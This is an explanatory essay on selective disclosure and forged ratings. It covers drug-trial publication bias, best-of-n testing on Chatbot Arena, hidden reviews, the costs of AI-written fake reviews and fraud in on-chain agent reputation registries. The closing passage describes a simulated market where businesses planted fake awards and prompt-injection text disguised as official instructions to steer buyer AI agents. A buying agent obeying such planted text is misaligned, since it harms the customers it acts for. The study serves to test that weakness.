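Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News*, looked for this mistake in a laboratory game in which one player, the sender, has information and chooses whether to show it to another, the receiver. Senders showed good news and withheld bad news, and they withheld more when they expected receivers to be less suspicious of silence. Their expectations were accurate on average. Many receivers were not suspicious enough unless they got repeated feedback on their guesses, which people choosing a surgeon or furniture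 seldom get.

### The best of n attempts

Someone who can repeat a measurement can make a bad product look good without hiding it, because one of the results will eventually be good by chance. Suppose every attempt has the same true value, chance adds normally distributed noise, and only the highest of n results becomes public. The table shows how far that result exceeds the true value on average, in standard deviations of the noise.

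| Attempts | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 25 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected excess | 0 | 0.56 | 0.85 | 1.16 | 1.54 | 1.97 | 2.25 | 2.51 |

The first few attempts bring most of the gain. Going from 10 attempts to 100 adds less than going from one to five, so a limit on attempts has to be very low to have much effect.

Researchers conventionally call a drug trial's result statistically significant when it lies at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. If a useless drug is tested in 25 trials, the best result will, on average, lie about 1.96 standard errors above zero. The chance that at least one trial shows a significant benefit is 47 percent, compared with 2.5 percent for a single trial.

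A reader who knows that a result is the best of ten attempts can subtract 1.54 standard deviations to get a fair estimate. She can't make this correction if she doesn't know how many attempts were made, because a result of 2 standard deviations may come from one attempt with a good product or from the best of 25 attempts with a worthless one.

*Prying Open the File Drawer* (Sparks, 2009) recounts the worst case for science that the psychologist Robert Rosenthal described in 1979. Journals might contain only the 5 percent of studies that found an effect by chance, while the other 95 percent sat unpublished in researchers' file drawers. To find out how close a real field comes to this, someone has to examine the unpublished studies.

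### Two records of the same drug trials

A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States must report its main trials to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), whether they went well or not. The FDA also receives the plan for each trial before it starts, so the company can't later pretend that the trial never took place. In *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008) compared the FDA's records on 12 antidepressants with what medical journals had published about them.

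*Effectiveness of antidepressants* reports that the FDA judged 38 of 74 antidepressant trials positive, and that journals published 37 of those 38. Only three of the other 36 were published as not positive. The remaining 33 were either unpublished or published in a way that made them look positive, as the science journalist Begley reported at the time. Since 23 trials in all went unpublished, including one of the positive ones, 22 of the 33 must have been unpublished and the other 11 published as if positive.

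Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) repeated the comparison for four antidepressants that the FDA approved between 2008 and 2013. The effect size in the table is the drug's average advantage over placebo, divided by the standard deviation of patients' scores.

| | Older drugs, FDA file | Older drugs, journals | Newer drugs, FDA file | Newer drugs, journals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trials | 74 | 51 | 30 | 24 |
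| Positive, or presented as positive | 51% | 94% | 50% | 71% |
| Effect size | 0.31 | 0.41 | 0.24 | 0.29 |

The journals inflated the effect of the older drugs by about a third. The excess ranged from 0.03 for one form of paroxetine to 0.22 for mirtazapine, so doctors who relied on journals could also misjudge which drug worked better.

A drug can look more effective than the full evidence supports when its company leaves trials unpublished. Journals published two trials of vilazodone, one of the newer drugs, and both were positive. The FDA file contained seven trials, and the five unpublished ones were all negative. The drug's effect size was 0.28 in the published trials and 0.16 across all seven.

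The filtering can also happen inside a trial. Two trials of desvenlafaxine, another newer drug, failed to show a significant benefit on the measure their sponsor had chosen in advance. They were published only in a single article, which pooled them and used a different method to handle patients who dropped out. With that method the combined result was significant, and it appeared first in the abstract. The two failures were reported on the fifth page of the results. When Turner and colleagues pooled the FDA's figures for the two trials, they found an effect of 0.10, which chance could easily explain. Such an article can be accurate in every number and still be a best-of-n report, where n is the number of analyses the company could have run.

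The overall result can mislead without anyone having planned it. The 2008 study could not establish whether companies had failed to submit their bad results or editors had rejected them, but either way those results are missing from the journals.

A common way to check for missing trials using only the journals is to plot each published trial's result against its size. If small trials report bigger benefits than large ones, small disappointing trials are probably missing. *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials* reports such plots for the 12 older drugs. They showed no sign of this pattern, although 23 of the 74 trials were missing, including two-thirds of those for bupropion.

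### Did registration bring the missing trials back?

A public register lets outsiders compare the trials that began with the trials that were published, as the FDA can. In 2004, an international committee of medical-journal editors announced that their journals would publish a trial only if it had been registered before it started. Registrations rose by 73 percent over five months in 2005. A US law of 2007 then made registration compulsory for many trials and called for a public database of their basic results.

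Reporting was better for the newer antidepressants. Journals openly reported 47 percent of the negative trials of these drugs (7 of 15), compared with 11 percent for the older ones (the 2022 study classifies one trial differently from the 2008 one). The absolute inflation of the effect size halved, from 0.10 to 0.05. The relative inflation fell less sharply, from about 32 percent to about 21 percent, because the newer drugs had a weaker effect.

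Turner and colleagues' list of the newer trials allows a more direct comparison between trials with and without a registry number, though they don't make it themselves. The list gives a number for 22 of the 30 trials. All 22 reached a journal in some form, two of them only in the pooled desvenlafaxine article. Six of the eight trials without a number never appeared in a journal. Among the negative trials, journals openly reported six of the eight with a number and one of the seven without.

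That is what we would expect if registration works, but five of the six missing trials tested the same drug, so they may reflect one publication strategy rather than separate decisions. The trials without a registration number may also be older, from a time when fewer people worried about unpublished results. Neither comparison includes drugs exempt from the new rules over the same years, which would be needed to support a causal claim.

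Companies also faced lawsuits over hidden antidepressant data, and researchers and campaigners began to name the worst offenders. Turner and colleagues think it reasonable to give the new rules much of the credit, but they accept that reporting might have improved substantially without them. The newer trials were also about three times as large, with a median of 440 patients, and larger trials may be harder for a company to leave unreported. Other researchers found less publication bias after the 2007 law among drugs for heart disease, diabetes and several psychiatric and neurological conditions. But they looked only at "pivotal" trials, a label that companies and regulators often attach after a trial has succeeded.

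One of Turner and colleagues' checks counted only doses that the FDA had clearly approved. The FDA approves the doses that did well, so this check leaves out many of the results that a company would want to hide. Among the doses it kept, the file and the journals both gave an effect of 0.33, so the remaining bias seems to disappear.

The rules have also been easy to ignore. By the time of the 2022 study, US authorities had left more than $5 billion in potential fines uncollected, and many journals that officially required advance registration still published trials registered late or not at all. Late registration defeats the purpose because a sponsor who has seen the data can choose which trials to list.

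### Twenty-seven private attempts

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, ranks AI models by public vote. A visitor types a question, receives answers from two anonymous models and picks the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into scores, and a 50-point lead means winning about 57 percent of the time. The site also lets companies test unreleased models under code names and see the results privately.

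Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, collected thousands of these contests between January and March 2025 and asked the anonymous models which company had trained them. By this rough method they attributed 27 private variants to Meta, shortly before it released Llama 4, 10 to Google, and none to academic laboratories. According to the paper's conference abstract, the provider with 27 variants then made one model public, and it entered the ranking in second place. Most of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard.

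"The Leaderboard Illusion" simulates a company that tests 20 variants of a model on Chatbot Arena and publishes only the best score, which gains it about 50 points. The paper also reports tests on the real site. Two identical copies of one Cohere model scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them, and two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine in between.

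LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes a gain of 100 points, which one passage of the paper still gives, and argues that the simulated gain depends on how much the researchers assumed variants differ. The two identical copies had overlapping margins of error. In LMArena's own simulation, 50 attempts with 3,000 votes each gained a company only about 11 points, and that gain shrinks as new visitors vote. The operators added that their policy, public since March 2024, lets every provider test as many variants as capacity allows. Their technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, makes the more basic objection that the paper's simulation mixes luck with real differences between variants, and that helping a company find its best model is part of a benchmark's job.

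The two sides agree more than their tone suggests. After 3,000 votes, a score has a standard error of about 6.3 points. An appendix by Singh and colleagues estimates that picking the best of 50 identical variants gains 17.7 points, but its approximation overestimates the gain for that number of variants. Multiplying the standard error by the factor of 2.25 in the table above gives about 14 points, not far from the operators' 11. The overlapping margins of error also don't refute the experiment with identical copies, because a company that enters repeatedly is exploiting that same noise.

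Now suppose the variants really differ, with a standard deviation of 20 points, as in the appendix's example. The highest-scoring of 50 variants will then be about 47 points above the average. About 43 of those points reflect a real preference among voters for that variant. The other 4 or so are luck, and fresh votes will remove only those.

The 43 points can mislead a reader who wants to know which company builds better models, because one company submitted the best of 50 variants and the other made only one attempt. That reader would need to know how many variants each company had tried. The score is fair for someone choosing a model to use, provided that the company releases the variant it tested.

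Meta did not meet the proviso. The Llama 4 model on the leaderboard was an experimental version that Meta had customised to please human voters. The leaderboard's operators said that Meta should have made this clearer, and they added the downloadable version as a separate entry (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). The votes were genuine, but they were for a different model from the one people could download.

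Arena's rules now address lucky scores and switched models. Its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, dated 30 April 2026, lets providers test several variants in private and withdraw any of them. If a provider then releases one, Arena labels its score preliminary until enough fresh votes come in, but doesn't specify how many. For early releases on the site, the provider has to confirm in writing that the tested model is the one it will release. A newer version, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, keeps these rules, but neither version requires anyone to publish how many variants a company tried.

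Singh and colleagues asked for a ban on withdrawing scores and suggested a limit of three variants at a time. With the limit alone, the best of three variants would still gain 0.85 standard deviations, more than a third of what the best of 50 gains.

### Reviews that shoppers never saw

A seller that hosts reviews on its own website can filter them more simply. The US Federal Trade Commission alleged in January 2022 that the clothing retailer Fashion Nova had withheld reviews with fewer than four stars while presenting the rest as the views of everyone who had submitted a review. It was the agency's first case about a company hiding negative reviews. The same practice would raise the mean rating of the shop with 100 reviews from 3.50 to 4.67.

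Shoppers might have wondered why there were no negative reviews, but they couldn't tell how many were missing, and the company allegedly presented the reviews as complete, which encouraged them to assume that none were. The company denied suppressing reviews. Its spokesman told The Verge, in a report that techyes reprints, that it had fixed "the website review issues" as soon as it learned of them in 2019.

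Fashion Nova agreed to pay $4.2 million, and the FTC made the settlement final that March. Customers later received nearly $2.4 million in more than 148,000 refunds, or about $16 each, according to Fox Business' *Retailer Fashion Nova suppressed negative online reviews, $2.4M going to customers*. The payment did not correct the metric itself, but the order also made the company post the reviews it had withheld for products still on sale, except obscene or irrelevant ones, as the law firm Hunton explains.

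The FTC also warned ten companies that manage reviews for other businesses, according to the law firm Alston & Bird (2022). Such services can help a business steer unhappy customers away before they write a review, which leaves no withheld review for a regulator to restore.

### Counting what is missing

A reader who knows how many records are missing can work out a range for the true rate without seeing them. Suppose a clinic publishes 50 results, of which 40 are successes. If a register shows that it treated 60 patients, its true success rate lies between 67 and 83 percent. If it treated 100, the rate lies between 40 and 90 percent. Knowing the count also makes the unravelling argument apply again, because patients can now hold the missing results against the clinic, which gives even a clinic that lost its records innocently a reason to find them.

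The FDA's file provides such a count because a company must contribute to it to get a drug approved, and because each trial is entered before its result is known. A public register provides one only if registration is compulsory and early. Registered Reports, which more than 300 journals had adopted or offered by late 2021, go further. Before a study begins, the journal reviews the plan and provisionally decides whether to publish the study, which removes the reason to hide a disappointing result. Leading medical journals have been slow to adopt them.

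Arena could report the number of private tests now, since they all run on its own servers. Arena already refuses to pause or end a test of a public model once the test has begun. If it applied that rule to private variants and published their scores, readers could see how many variants a company had tried before one won. Readers would still not see variants that a company had tried out on its own paid testers, and companies might test more variants that way if public failures became embarrassing.

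The number of buyers is a weaker guide to interpreting reviews than it seems, because most buyers never write one. If 100 of 1,000 buyers post reviews with a mean of 4.67, the mean for all 1,000 could be anything from 1.4 to almost 5. It helps more if somebody other than the seller chooses whom to ask, either every buyer or a random sample, and publishes how many were asked and how many answered.

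Readers may also need help to use a count. In an earlier version of their disclosure experiments, Jin, Luca and Martin (2015) told receivers how often senders at each quality level had disclosed, and the receivers' guesses about silent senders improved. Printing "results missing for 50 of 100 patients" beside a clinic's success rate would probably help readers more than a general warning that clinics report selectively.

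## How much cheaper do AI systems make forged inputs?

AI matters mainly for spoofing, because filtering takes no writing. A chatbot can write a passable restaurant review in seconds, so the text is now almost free, but most of the forger's other costs have fallen much less. The forger still needs an account with a history that makes it look real, and some sites also require a purchase. Somebody also has to organise the work and risk getting caught.

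### What a forger pays for

*The Role of AI in Online Reviews* (Lerman, Rigbi and Dover, 2026) lists what OpenAI charged for its models in 2023 and 2024. OpenAI bills by the token, a piece of text that averages about three-quarters of a word. A 33-word review, the average length on Trustpilot, takes roughly 45 tokens, and the instructions for writing it might take 500. At those prices, generating a thousand reviews would have cost about $1.09 in March 2023 and 10 cents in July 2024.

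Fake comments were cheap even before chatbots became popular. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* cites a 2022 study in which ten euros bought about 200 fake comments on a typical social media post. At five cents per comment, including the account, cheaper writing could save little, so AI has probably improved the quality of cheap fakes more than it has lowered their price.

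Accounts cost more than text because most platforms send a code to a phone number before opening an account. Vendors with thousands of SIM cards receive these codes and sell them. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025) introduced the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index, which tracks the daily price of a code for more than 500 platforms in 197 countries. In the year to July 2025, a code cost an average of $4.93 in Japan, $3.24 in Australia, $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in Britain and $0.08 in Russia. SIM cards are expensive in Japan and Australia, and buyers there have to show photo ID. The global average was $1.02 for WhatsApp, $0.12 for Amazon and $0.10 for X.

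These are list prices, and not every code works. When the Cambridge researchers tried to verify fake US Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21 percent of the time with one large vendor and over 90 percent with another. Much of the difference came from the type of number, because platforms block many cheap virtual ones. Unless the first vendor refunds failures, an account verified through it costs nearly five times the list price. AI does little to change this because a language model can't produce SIM cards.

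An account with a plausible history costs still more. CNA's *Sold for S$5 per post* (2026) investigated two suppliers of fake reviews in Singapore. According to The Independent Singapore's *Fake 5-star reviews for S$5 per post*, one advertisement offered S$1 to S$2 per review, while another offered S$5 to owners of older Google accounts with a record of contributions. The difference of S$3 to S$4 is a rough estimate of what the history adds to the price. But these are advertised rates, and CNA's reporter posted seven reviews without being paid. An AI agent could save labour by making harmless posts from an account for a year, but the forger would still have to wait that long.

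A business can also forge reviews using its own customers' names and purchase histories. CCCS's *Action Taken Against Lambency Detailing for AI-Generated Fake Reviews on Sgcarmart.com* (2025) describes a Singapore car-care company that posted five-star reviews under its customers' names for two years. The company used ChatGPT to write them from details of the services each customer had bought (Mothership, 2025). Using real customers' names cost nothing but made discovery more likely, and the regulator began investigating after a customer found a review she had never written.

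On sites that check purchases, the transaction is by far the largest cost of a fake review. It comes to about $14 on Amazon, and AI doesn't reduce it.

The table estimates the saving if the text cost nothing, assuming that a human writer takes two minutes per review and is paid $15 an hour, or 50 cents a review. It converts Singapore dollars at 77 US cents and leaves out risk and overheads.

| Forged review | Cost apart from writing | Total with human writer | Saving if text is free |
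|---|---|---|---|
| New account, US phone code | $0.26 | $0.76 | 66% |
| Recruited poster, any account | $1.15 | $1.65 | 30% |
| Recruited poster, older account | $3.85 | $4.35 | 11% |
| Amazon verified purchase | $14.00 | $14.50 | 3% |

All of these savings are much smaller than the tenfold fall in forging costs that made scores much less informative in the weight model. The first row is the least realistic because a site may quickly remove reviews from a brand-new account.

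### The Singapore supplier who still paid people

On 30 September 2026, Singapore's competition regulator announced its largest fake-review case so far by number of businesses. The Straits Times' *Competition watchdog takes action against fake review provider, 45 businesses* reports that Julian Tung, who ran the websites BuyReviewSG and GetReviewSG, had supplied fake reviews to about 100 businesses since at least 2023. The reviews were for Google, Facebook, Tripadvisor, Yelp, Trustpilot and other sites. Clients could use a calculator to work out how many five-star reviews they needed to reach the Google rating they wanted.

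Tung used generative AI to vary the style of the reviews and add local details and small imperfections. Some reviews began with doubts about the business and ended with praise. He later added an online dashboard that could generate reviews based on a client's existing four- and five-star reviews. Clients could edit the new reviews before publication.

But he recruited people through Telegram to post the reviews instead of using AI. He paid them to publish the prepared text and rating, and told them not to post duplicates. If a platform removed reviews, he replaced up to 30 percent of the number the client had bought, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *45商家买假评论 竞消委采取执法行动*. If he paid posters S$1 to S$2 per review, the rate in the advertisement that CNA's reporter answered, these replacements cost him at most 60 cents in wages per review sold.

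This suggests that he couldn't cheaply produce accounts with believable owners. A recruit brings a real phone, a local connection and years of ordinary activity, none of which a code from a SIM farm supplies. But Tung started when AI agents were much worse at operating websites, so he may just have stuck with a system that worked. This is also a case that a regulator discovered. Suppliers who ran every account with software would have no recruits to give them away, so they may be missing from the public record.

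Getting caught was not very expensive. The regulator investigated 47 of Tung's clients in its first phase, and 45 admitted buying fake reviews. They agreed to stop, remove the fakes and publish apologies online and at their premises for six months. The other two declined the regulator's terms and are still under investigation. Tung also agreed to stop and apologise, and volunteered to donate his proceeds to charity. One of the 45 was a funeral home, which may well lose more money from publishing the apologies than it spent on the reviews.

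### Networks that software runs

Forgers could run large numbers of accounts long before generative AI. Michael Smith's streaming accounts needed only ordinary software, because pressing play takes no judgement. Comments and conversations are harder to automate, since a thousand accounts that repeat one sentence are easy to spot. A language model can write different comments for each account and reply to other users.

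The University of Cambridge cites a study that found 1,140 accounts on X using generative AI to hold automated conversations. At the index's average price for X, phone verification codes for all of them would cost about $114. Jon Roozenbeek, who co-led the Cambridge study, says that bot armies are becoming more persuasive and harder to spot. That is his expert judgement, as the index measures only what accounts cost and how many are for sale.

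The security researcher's half-million Moltbook registrations were only a demonstration, and most established platforms ask for at least a phone number.

Prices also respond to demand. In the 30 days before 61 national elections, the cost of a phone code rose by an average of 12 percent for Telegram and 15 percent for WhatsApp. Both apps show an account's phone number, so a foreign number would look suspicious and the forger has to buy a local one. The researchers found no such rise for Facebook or Instagram, where most readers would not notice that an account discussing their election is from another country. They attribute the increases to influence operations, although they did not observe who bought the codes.

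### Trustpilot after an OpenAI release

Lerman and colleagues looked for a change in the reviews people post. They obtained 13.8 million Trustpilot reviews of 136,750 companies from 2023 and 2024, and identified ten dates on which OpenAI released a model, cut a price or did both. If forgers use these models, fake reviews should change soon after those dates.

Lerman and colleagues compared verified and unverified reviews on Trustpilot instead of trying to identify individual fakes. Trustpilot marks about 60 percent of reviews as verified, meaning that it can link them to a confirmed transaction or experience. The other 40 percent are easier to forge. For each date, the researchers compared the seven days before with the seven days after, leaving out the day itself, and subtracted the change in verified reviews from the change in unverified ones. This removes the effect of any shock that affects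 both kinds equally. The windows contained 2.8 million reviews of 72,298 companies.

| Type of event | Average rating (stars) | One-star share (points) | Five-star share (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten dates | −0.017 | +0.34 | −0.46 |
| Four releases | −0.032 | +0.70 | −0.86 |
| Four price cuts | −0.005 (n.s.) | −0.02 (n.s.) | −0.16 (n.s.) |
| Two dates with both | −0.011 (n.s.) | +0.20 (n.s.) | −0.34 (n.s.) |

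The figures are changes in unverified reviews relative to verified ones, and "n.s." means not statistically significant. Ratings dipped most three to five days after an event, then recovered. The total number of reviews did not change significantly.

The effects are small. The windows contain about 56,000 unverified reviews a week, so 0.34 points corresponds to roughly 190 reviews a week across the whole site. The conversion is rough because the estimates average over companies and days, not individual reviews.

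It makes sense that releases matter more than price cuts. Forgers saved about a tenth of a cent per review between March 2023 and July 2024, which is unlikely to change their plans, whereas a better model might write more convincing complaints. The only price cut with a significant effect on average ratings came in March 2023, on the day OpenAI first let outside programmers build on ChatGPT's model. The four releases without a price cut all fell between May and December 2024, but two price cuts in the same months had no significant effect, so timing alone probably doesn't explain the difference.

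There were still only ten dates and four releases. The statistical tests treat thousands of companies as independent, but they all went through the same few weeks. If the gap between unverified and verified ratings often moves this much from one week to the next, the results could be due to chance. Repeating the calculation for many weeks without a release would help settle this.

### Attacks on rivals, or missing praise?

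Lerman and colleagues think the most plausible explanation is that businesses used AI to attack competitors. A fake one-star review could come from any of the target's rivals, so it is harder to trace than a fake five-star review, which points to the business it praises. Negative reviews may also influence buyers more. A convincing complaint needs more detail than generic praise, so a better model might improve it more.

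They admit that the platform's filter could be responsible instead. Trustpilot removes about 6 percent of reviews as fake, and the data contain only those that remain. If the filter catches self-praise more easily than attacks, AI could be producing a lot of praise that never appears in the data, which would explain why five-star reviews didn't increase. But their share also fell, and the filter could explain that only if it removed praise that would previously have got through, perhaps because a wave of AI-written fakes made it stricter.

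The published estimates allow a rough test of whether one-star reviews were added or five-star reviews went missing. Suppose a company has 100 unverified reviews, of which 40 have one star, 50 have five and 10 are in between. Adding a one-star review raises the one-star share by 0.59 points and lowers the five-star share by 0.50. Removing a five-star review raises the one-star share by 0.40 points and lowers the five-star share by 0.51. Whatever the starting mix, extra one-star reviews cannot lower the five-star share by more than they raise the one-star share. On Trustpilot, the five-star share fell by 0.46 points and the one-star share rose by only 0.34, which looks more like missing five-star reviews.

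The difference of 0.12 points is only about the size of either estimate's standard error, so attacks can't be ruled out. But the same pattern appears in the two groups of companies where the effect was strongest. Among the quarter with the fewest reviews, counting only companies with at least 50, the five-star share fell by 1.17 points and the one-star share rose by 0.60. Among the quarter with the most reviews, the figures were 0.77 and 0.33. The rise in one-star reviews was not statistically significant in either group.

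Attacks should also increase the number of one-star reviews, but unverified one-star reviews did not increase relative to verified reviews after the events. Lerman and colleagues place little weight on their review counts, which can't support either explanation because the two kinds of review were already following different trends beforehand.

The researchers give two reasons to doubt that a simple change in filtering explains their results. A change to the filter should affect all companies, but they found effects mainly among the smallest and largest. Slightly more companies also received between 20 and 99 unverified reviews in a day after releases, which suggests organised campaigns. Most of that increase followed the release on 18 December 2024, and Christmas shopping in the week after it could produce such bursts without any AI. But Christmas shopping can't explain the drop in ratings,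 which was about as large after the May and September releases.

Lerman and colleagues expected AI-written reviews to resemble one another more than human ones do, but unverified reviews became neither more alike nor longer, so the text offers little evidence that AI wrote them. If there were extra complaints, some might have come from real customers who used a new model to write them. The study is good evidence that something changed on Trustpilot around these releases, but only weak evidence that businesses were attacking their rivals. In the Singapore cases, where investigators know who paid, the businesses were buying praise for themselves.

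### Can anyone recognise an AI-written review?

Human readers can't tell AI-written reviews from real ones, at least when the forger takes some care. In *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'*, Meng, Harvey and colleagues (2025) took 25 real Amazon reviews of home and kitchen products and had OpenAI's o1 model write 25 fakes. They told the model to vary the length, use slang sparingly and make about five mistakes for every ten reviews. A representative sample of 300 British adults then judged which reviews were real and got 50.8 percent right, about the same as chance.

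People were too suspicious of positive reviews and had particular trouble recognising negative fakes. General-purpose language models did no better than people but erred in the opposite direction, classifying most reviews as genuine. A forger needs only one method that works, so the result matters even though the test covered only one product category and used only one model to write the fakes.

Software trained specifically to detect AI text does far better. Jabarian and Imas's *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025) tested three commercial detectors and an open-source one on several kinds of writing, including Amazon and restaurant reviews. According to The Decoder, the best, Pangram, generally made errors on less than 1 percent of short texts, though it missed 2 percent of the restaurant reviews written by Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. The open-source detector wrongly flagged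 up to 78 percent of human texts as AI-written, according to BFI's brief on the study, also titled *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025).

Suppose 500 of 10,000 reviews are AI-written, and a detector misses 2 percent of those and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest. It catches 490 AI-written reviews and flags 95 human-written ones, so about one in six of its flags is wrong. It would flag 7,410 human-written reviews if its false-alarm rate were 78 percent.

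Real reviews are often shorter than those in the test. The test reviews were 80 to 130 words long, according to Chicago Booth, which notes that passages under 50 words tend to be harder to classify. Reviews average 33 words on Trustpilot and averaged 30 in the Amazon sample that Meng and colleagues examined.

AI text is also harder to detect when it imitates existing writing. Epoch AI, a research organisation, tested the same three commercial detectors on blogs, fiction and scientific writing. The detectors missed at most 0.7 percent of AI text written from a simple prompt, but did much worse when the model had samples of a particular author's style to copy. The test did not include reviews, but Tung's dashboard similarly produced new reviews from a client's existing ones.

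Even a perfect detector of AI-written text would not show whether a review is honest, which is what buyers care about. It would flag a real customer's honest complaint if she had asked a chatbot to tidy it up, and it would pass a false five-star review that a paid poster wrote by hand.

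## What happens when AI agents rate and choose one another?

Most of the fake reviews and stars described so far were meant to influence people. But AI agents have begun to buy services from one another, and like people, they have to choose among suppliers they don't know. An agent that needs a contract translated might search a public list for translation agents, compare their ratings, pay one a few cents, and post its own rating. All this can happen in seconds without a person looking at the ratings.

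### A rating system that nobody runs

Ethereum's *ERC-8004*, a technical standard launched in January 2026, provides both the list and the ratings. It keeps them on blockchains, public ledgers that anyone can add to for a fee but nobody can edit unnoticed. People and agents use a blockchain through wallets, which are accounts controlled by a secret key, and one person can create any number of wallets.

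ERC-8004's identity registry gives each agent a number and a link to a file describing its services. Its reputation registry stores ratings as feedback records, each containing the rater's wallet address, the agent's number, a score, and up to two labels for what the score measures, such as reliability. Raters can attach proof that they paid the agent, but this is optional and the registry does not check it. A planned registry for independent checks of agents' work was not yet running in May 2026.

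*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) calls settings like this "open environments", where agents use public infrastructure with no central authority. Amazon can delete a fake review, but on ERC-8004 only the wallet that posted a rating can withdraw it. The registry blocks owners from rating their own agent with a wallet linked to it, but they can open another wallet and use that.

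Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, collected every registration and rating on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Feedback records | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
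| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Share of records from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Median cost of posting one record | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |
| Rated agents with no feedback left after removing flagged records | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

Only about 12,000 of the 173,473 registered agents had a valid file that listed a service. The paper's abstract calls these services "live", but the researchers checked only whether the file listed one, so the number that worked may be lower. On Ethereum, 446 bulk transactions created almost half of all the agents. Another 49,187 agents, nearly all on BNB Smart Chain, share the description "AI-driven multi-chain trading agent with on-chain reputation". Reserving an identity for later use is not dishonest, but the number of registrations is a poor measure of how many agents are operating.

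The three blockchains together hold about 155,000 feedback records, only about 2 percent of them on Ethereum. According to Xiong and colleagues, earlier studies of ERC-8004 covered only Ethereum, so they left out most of the ratings.

### A reputation for a quarter of a cent

Anyone who asks the registry for an agent's score gets a plain average, and a single rating can be any number up to 10³⁸, positive or negative. Suppose an agent has n ratings with a mean of m. A forger can move the mean to any target τ with one record of this value:

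v = (n + 1)τ − nm

The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings with a mean of 99.9. One rating of about −155,000 would reduce its mean to zero.

Limiting scores to between 0 and 100 would prevent this, but most agents have so few ratings that the limit would not help much. The median agent that Xiong and colleagues tested needs one more rating of 100 to reach a mean of 90, and between 68 and 88 percent of agents, depending on the blockchain, need no more than five. The median cost of making or ruining a reputation is therefore the fee for one record, which ranges from about a quarter of a cent on Base to 5.5 cents on Ethereum. A phone code for a fake Amazon account costs 12 cents, which would pay for 44 records on Base, although a forger who wants a new wallet for each record also has to put money in each wallet.

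These costs apply when a reader averages everyone's ratings. ERC-8004 warns against averaging and is designed for readers to choose which reviewers to trust. A forger would then have to get onto a reader's list of trusted reviewers. But Xiong and colleagues found that the services meant to rate the reviewers don't exist yet, so a newcomer has little to base such a list on.

Among agents on Base whose payments the researchers could trace, the median agent had received 70 cents in total, 259 times the cost of a record. This revenue doesn't measure the profit from forging, but one extra sale could cover the cost of a record. The small sums also suggest that few purchases depended on these ratings yet.

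### Who funded the reviewers?

A new wallet needs money for fees, and the blockchain shows where its first money came from. Xiong and colleagues traced each reviewer's wallet back to its first funder, then to that funder's first funder, and so on. They flagged reviewers whose wallets led back to the same source, including across blockchains.

Some groups of reviewers are hard to explain as independent customers. On BNB Smart Chain, one funder funded 20 reviewers who wrote 21,863 records, about three-quarters of all the feedback there. Nearly three-quarters of their scores were exactly 70. On Base, one operator funded 80 wallets that each gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of the wallets were never used again.

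However, strangers can have the same first funder. Thousands of customers may buy cryptocurrency on an exchange and move it to new wallets, which then all get their first money from the exchange's wallet. Xiong and colleagues excluded funders that are smart contracts (programs on the blockchain), but they don't mention excluding exchanges. A company that gives new users wallets with a little money in them would also make those users look coordinated.

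Such mistakes seem most likely on Ethereum. The 454 or so flagged reviewers there wrote fewer than three records each, while the other 164 wrote about 11 each, so the flagged ones look more like occasional customers than people forging reviews in bulk. Among agents that offer a service and have other ratings, removing the flagged reviewers' ratings lowers the median score by 15.9 points. The researchers see this as a sign that forgers are promoting the most attractive agents. But real customers would also mostly rate agents that offer a service, and happy customers would raise those agents' scores.

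On Base, 770 records came with proof of payment, and the method flagged 713 of them. Xiong and colleagues report in an appendix that 669 of the 770 cite a payment code that matches a real transaction, so at least 612 of the flagged records must point to a real payment. Some of these reviewers may be real customers whom the method wrongly flagged. Others may have paid an accomplice or copied the code from someone else's payment, since the registry doesn't check who made the payment.

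The method also misses coordinated reviewers, because a careful forger can fund each wallet from a different source. The 80 wallets on Base got their money through a smart contract, so they appear to fall outside the flagged share even though they are among the clearest cases.

Coordinated ratings can also be accurate. On BNB Smart Chain, 154 agents had both flagged and unflagged ratings, and the flagged ones lowered their scores by a median of 9.1 points. The flagged ratings could be attacks on rivals or come from an automated rating service that runs many wallets and is stricter than other reviewers. If they come from such a service, the individual scores might be right, but the number of independent reviewers would still be overstated.

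Even so, most of the ratings on BNB Smart Chain and Base probably don't come from independent customers. On BNB Smart Chain, that follows from the 20 reviewers alone. On Base, 41 percent of the rated agents had no link to a file describing what they offered. The exact percentages of flagged reviewers are less reliable, especially on Ethereum, and they don't show whether any buyer chose a worse agent because of the ratings. Researchers have instead used simulated markets to study how agents respond to false information.

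### Michelin stars that nobody awarded

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulated a market in which AI agents bought Mexican food or building work for invented customers from agents that represented invented businesses. The buyer's agent searched for suitable businesses, exchanged messages with them, received offers and paid for one. The researchers put false claims in some businesses' descriptions, including fake awards, invented praise from customers, and warnings about food poisoning at nearby restaurants. Other descriptions contained text disguised as an official instruction to choose that business, a trick known as prompt injection.

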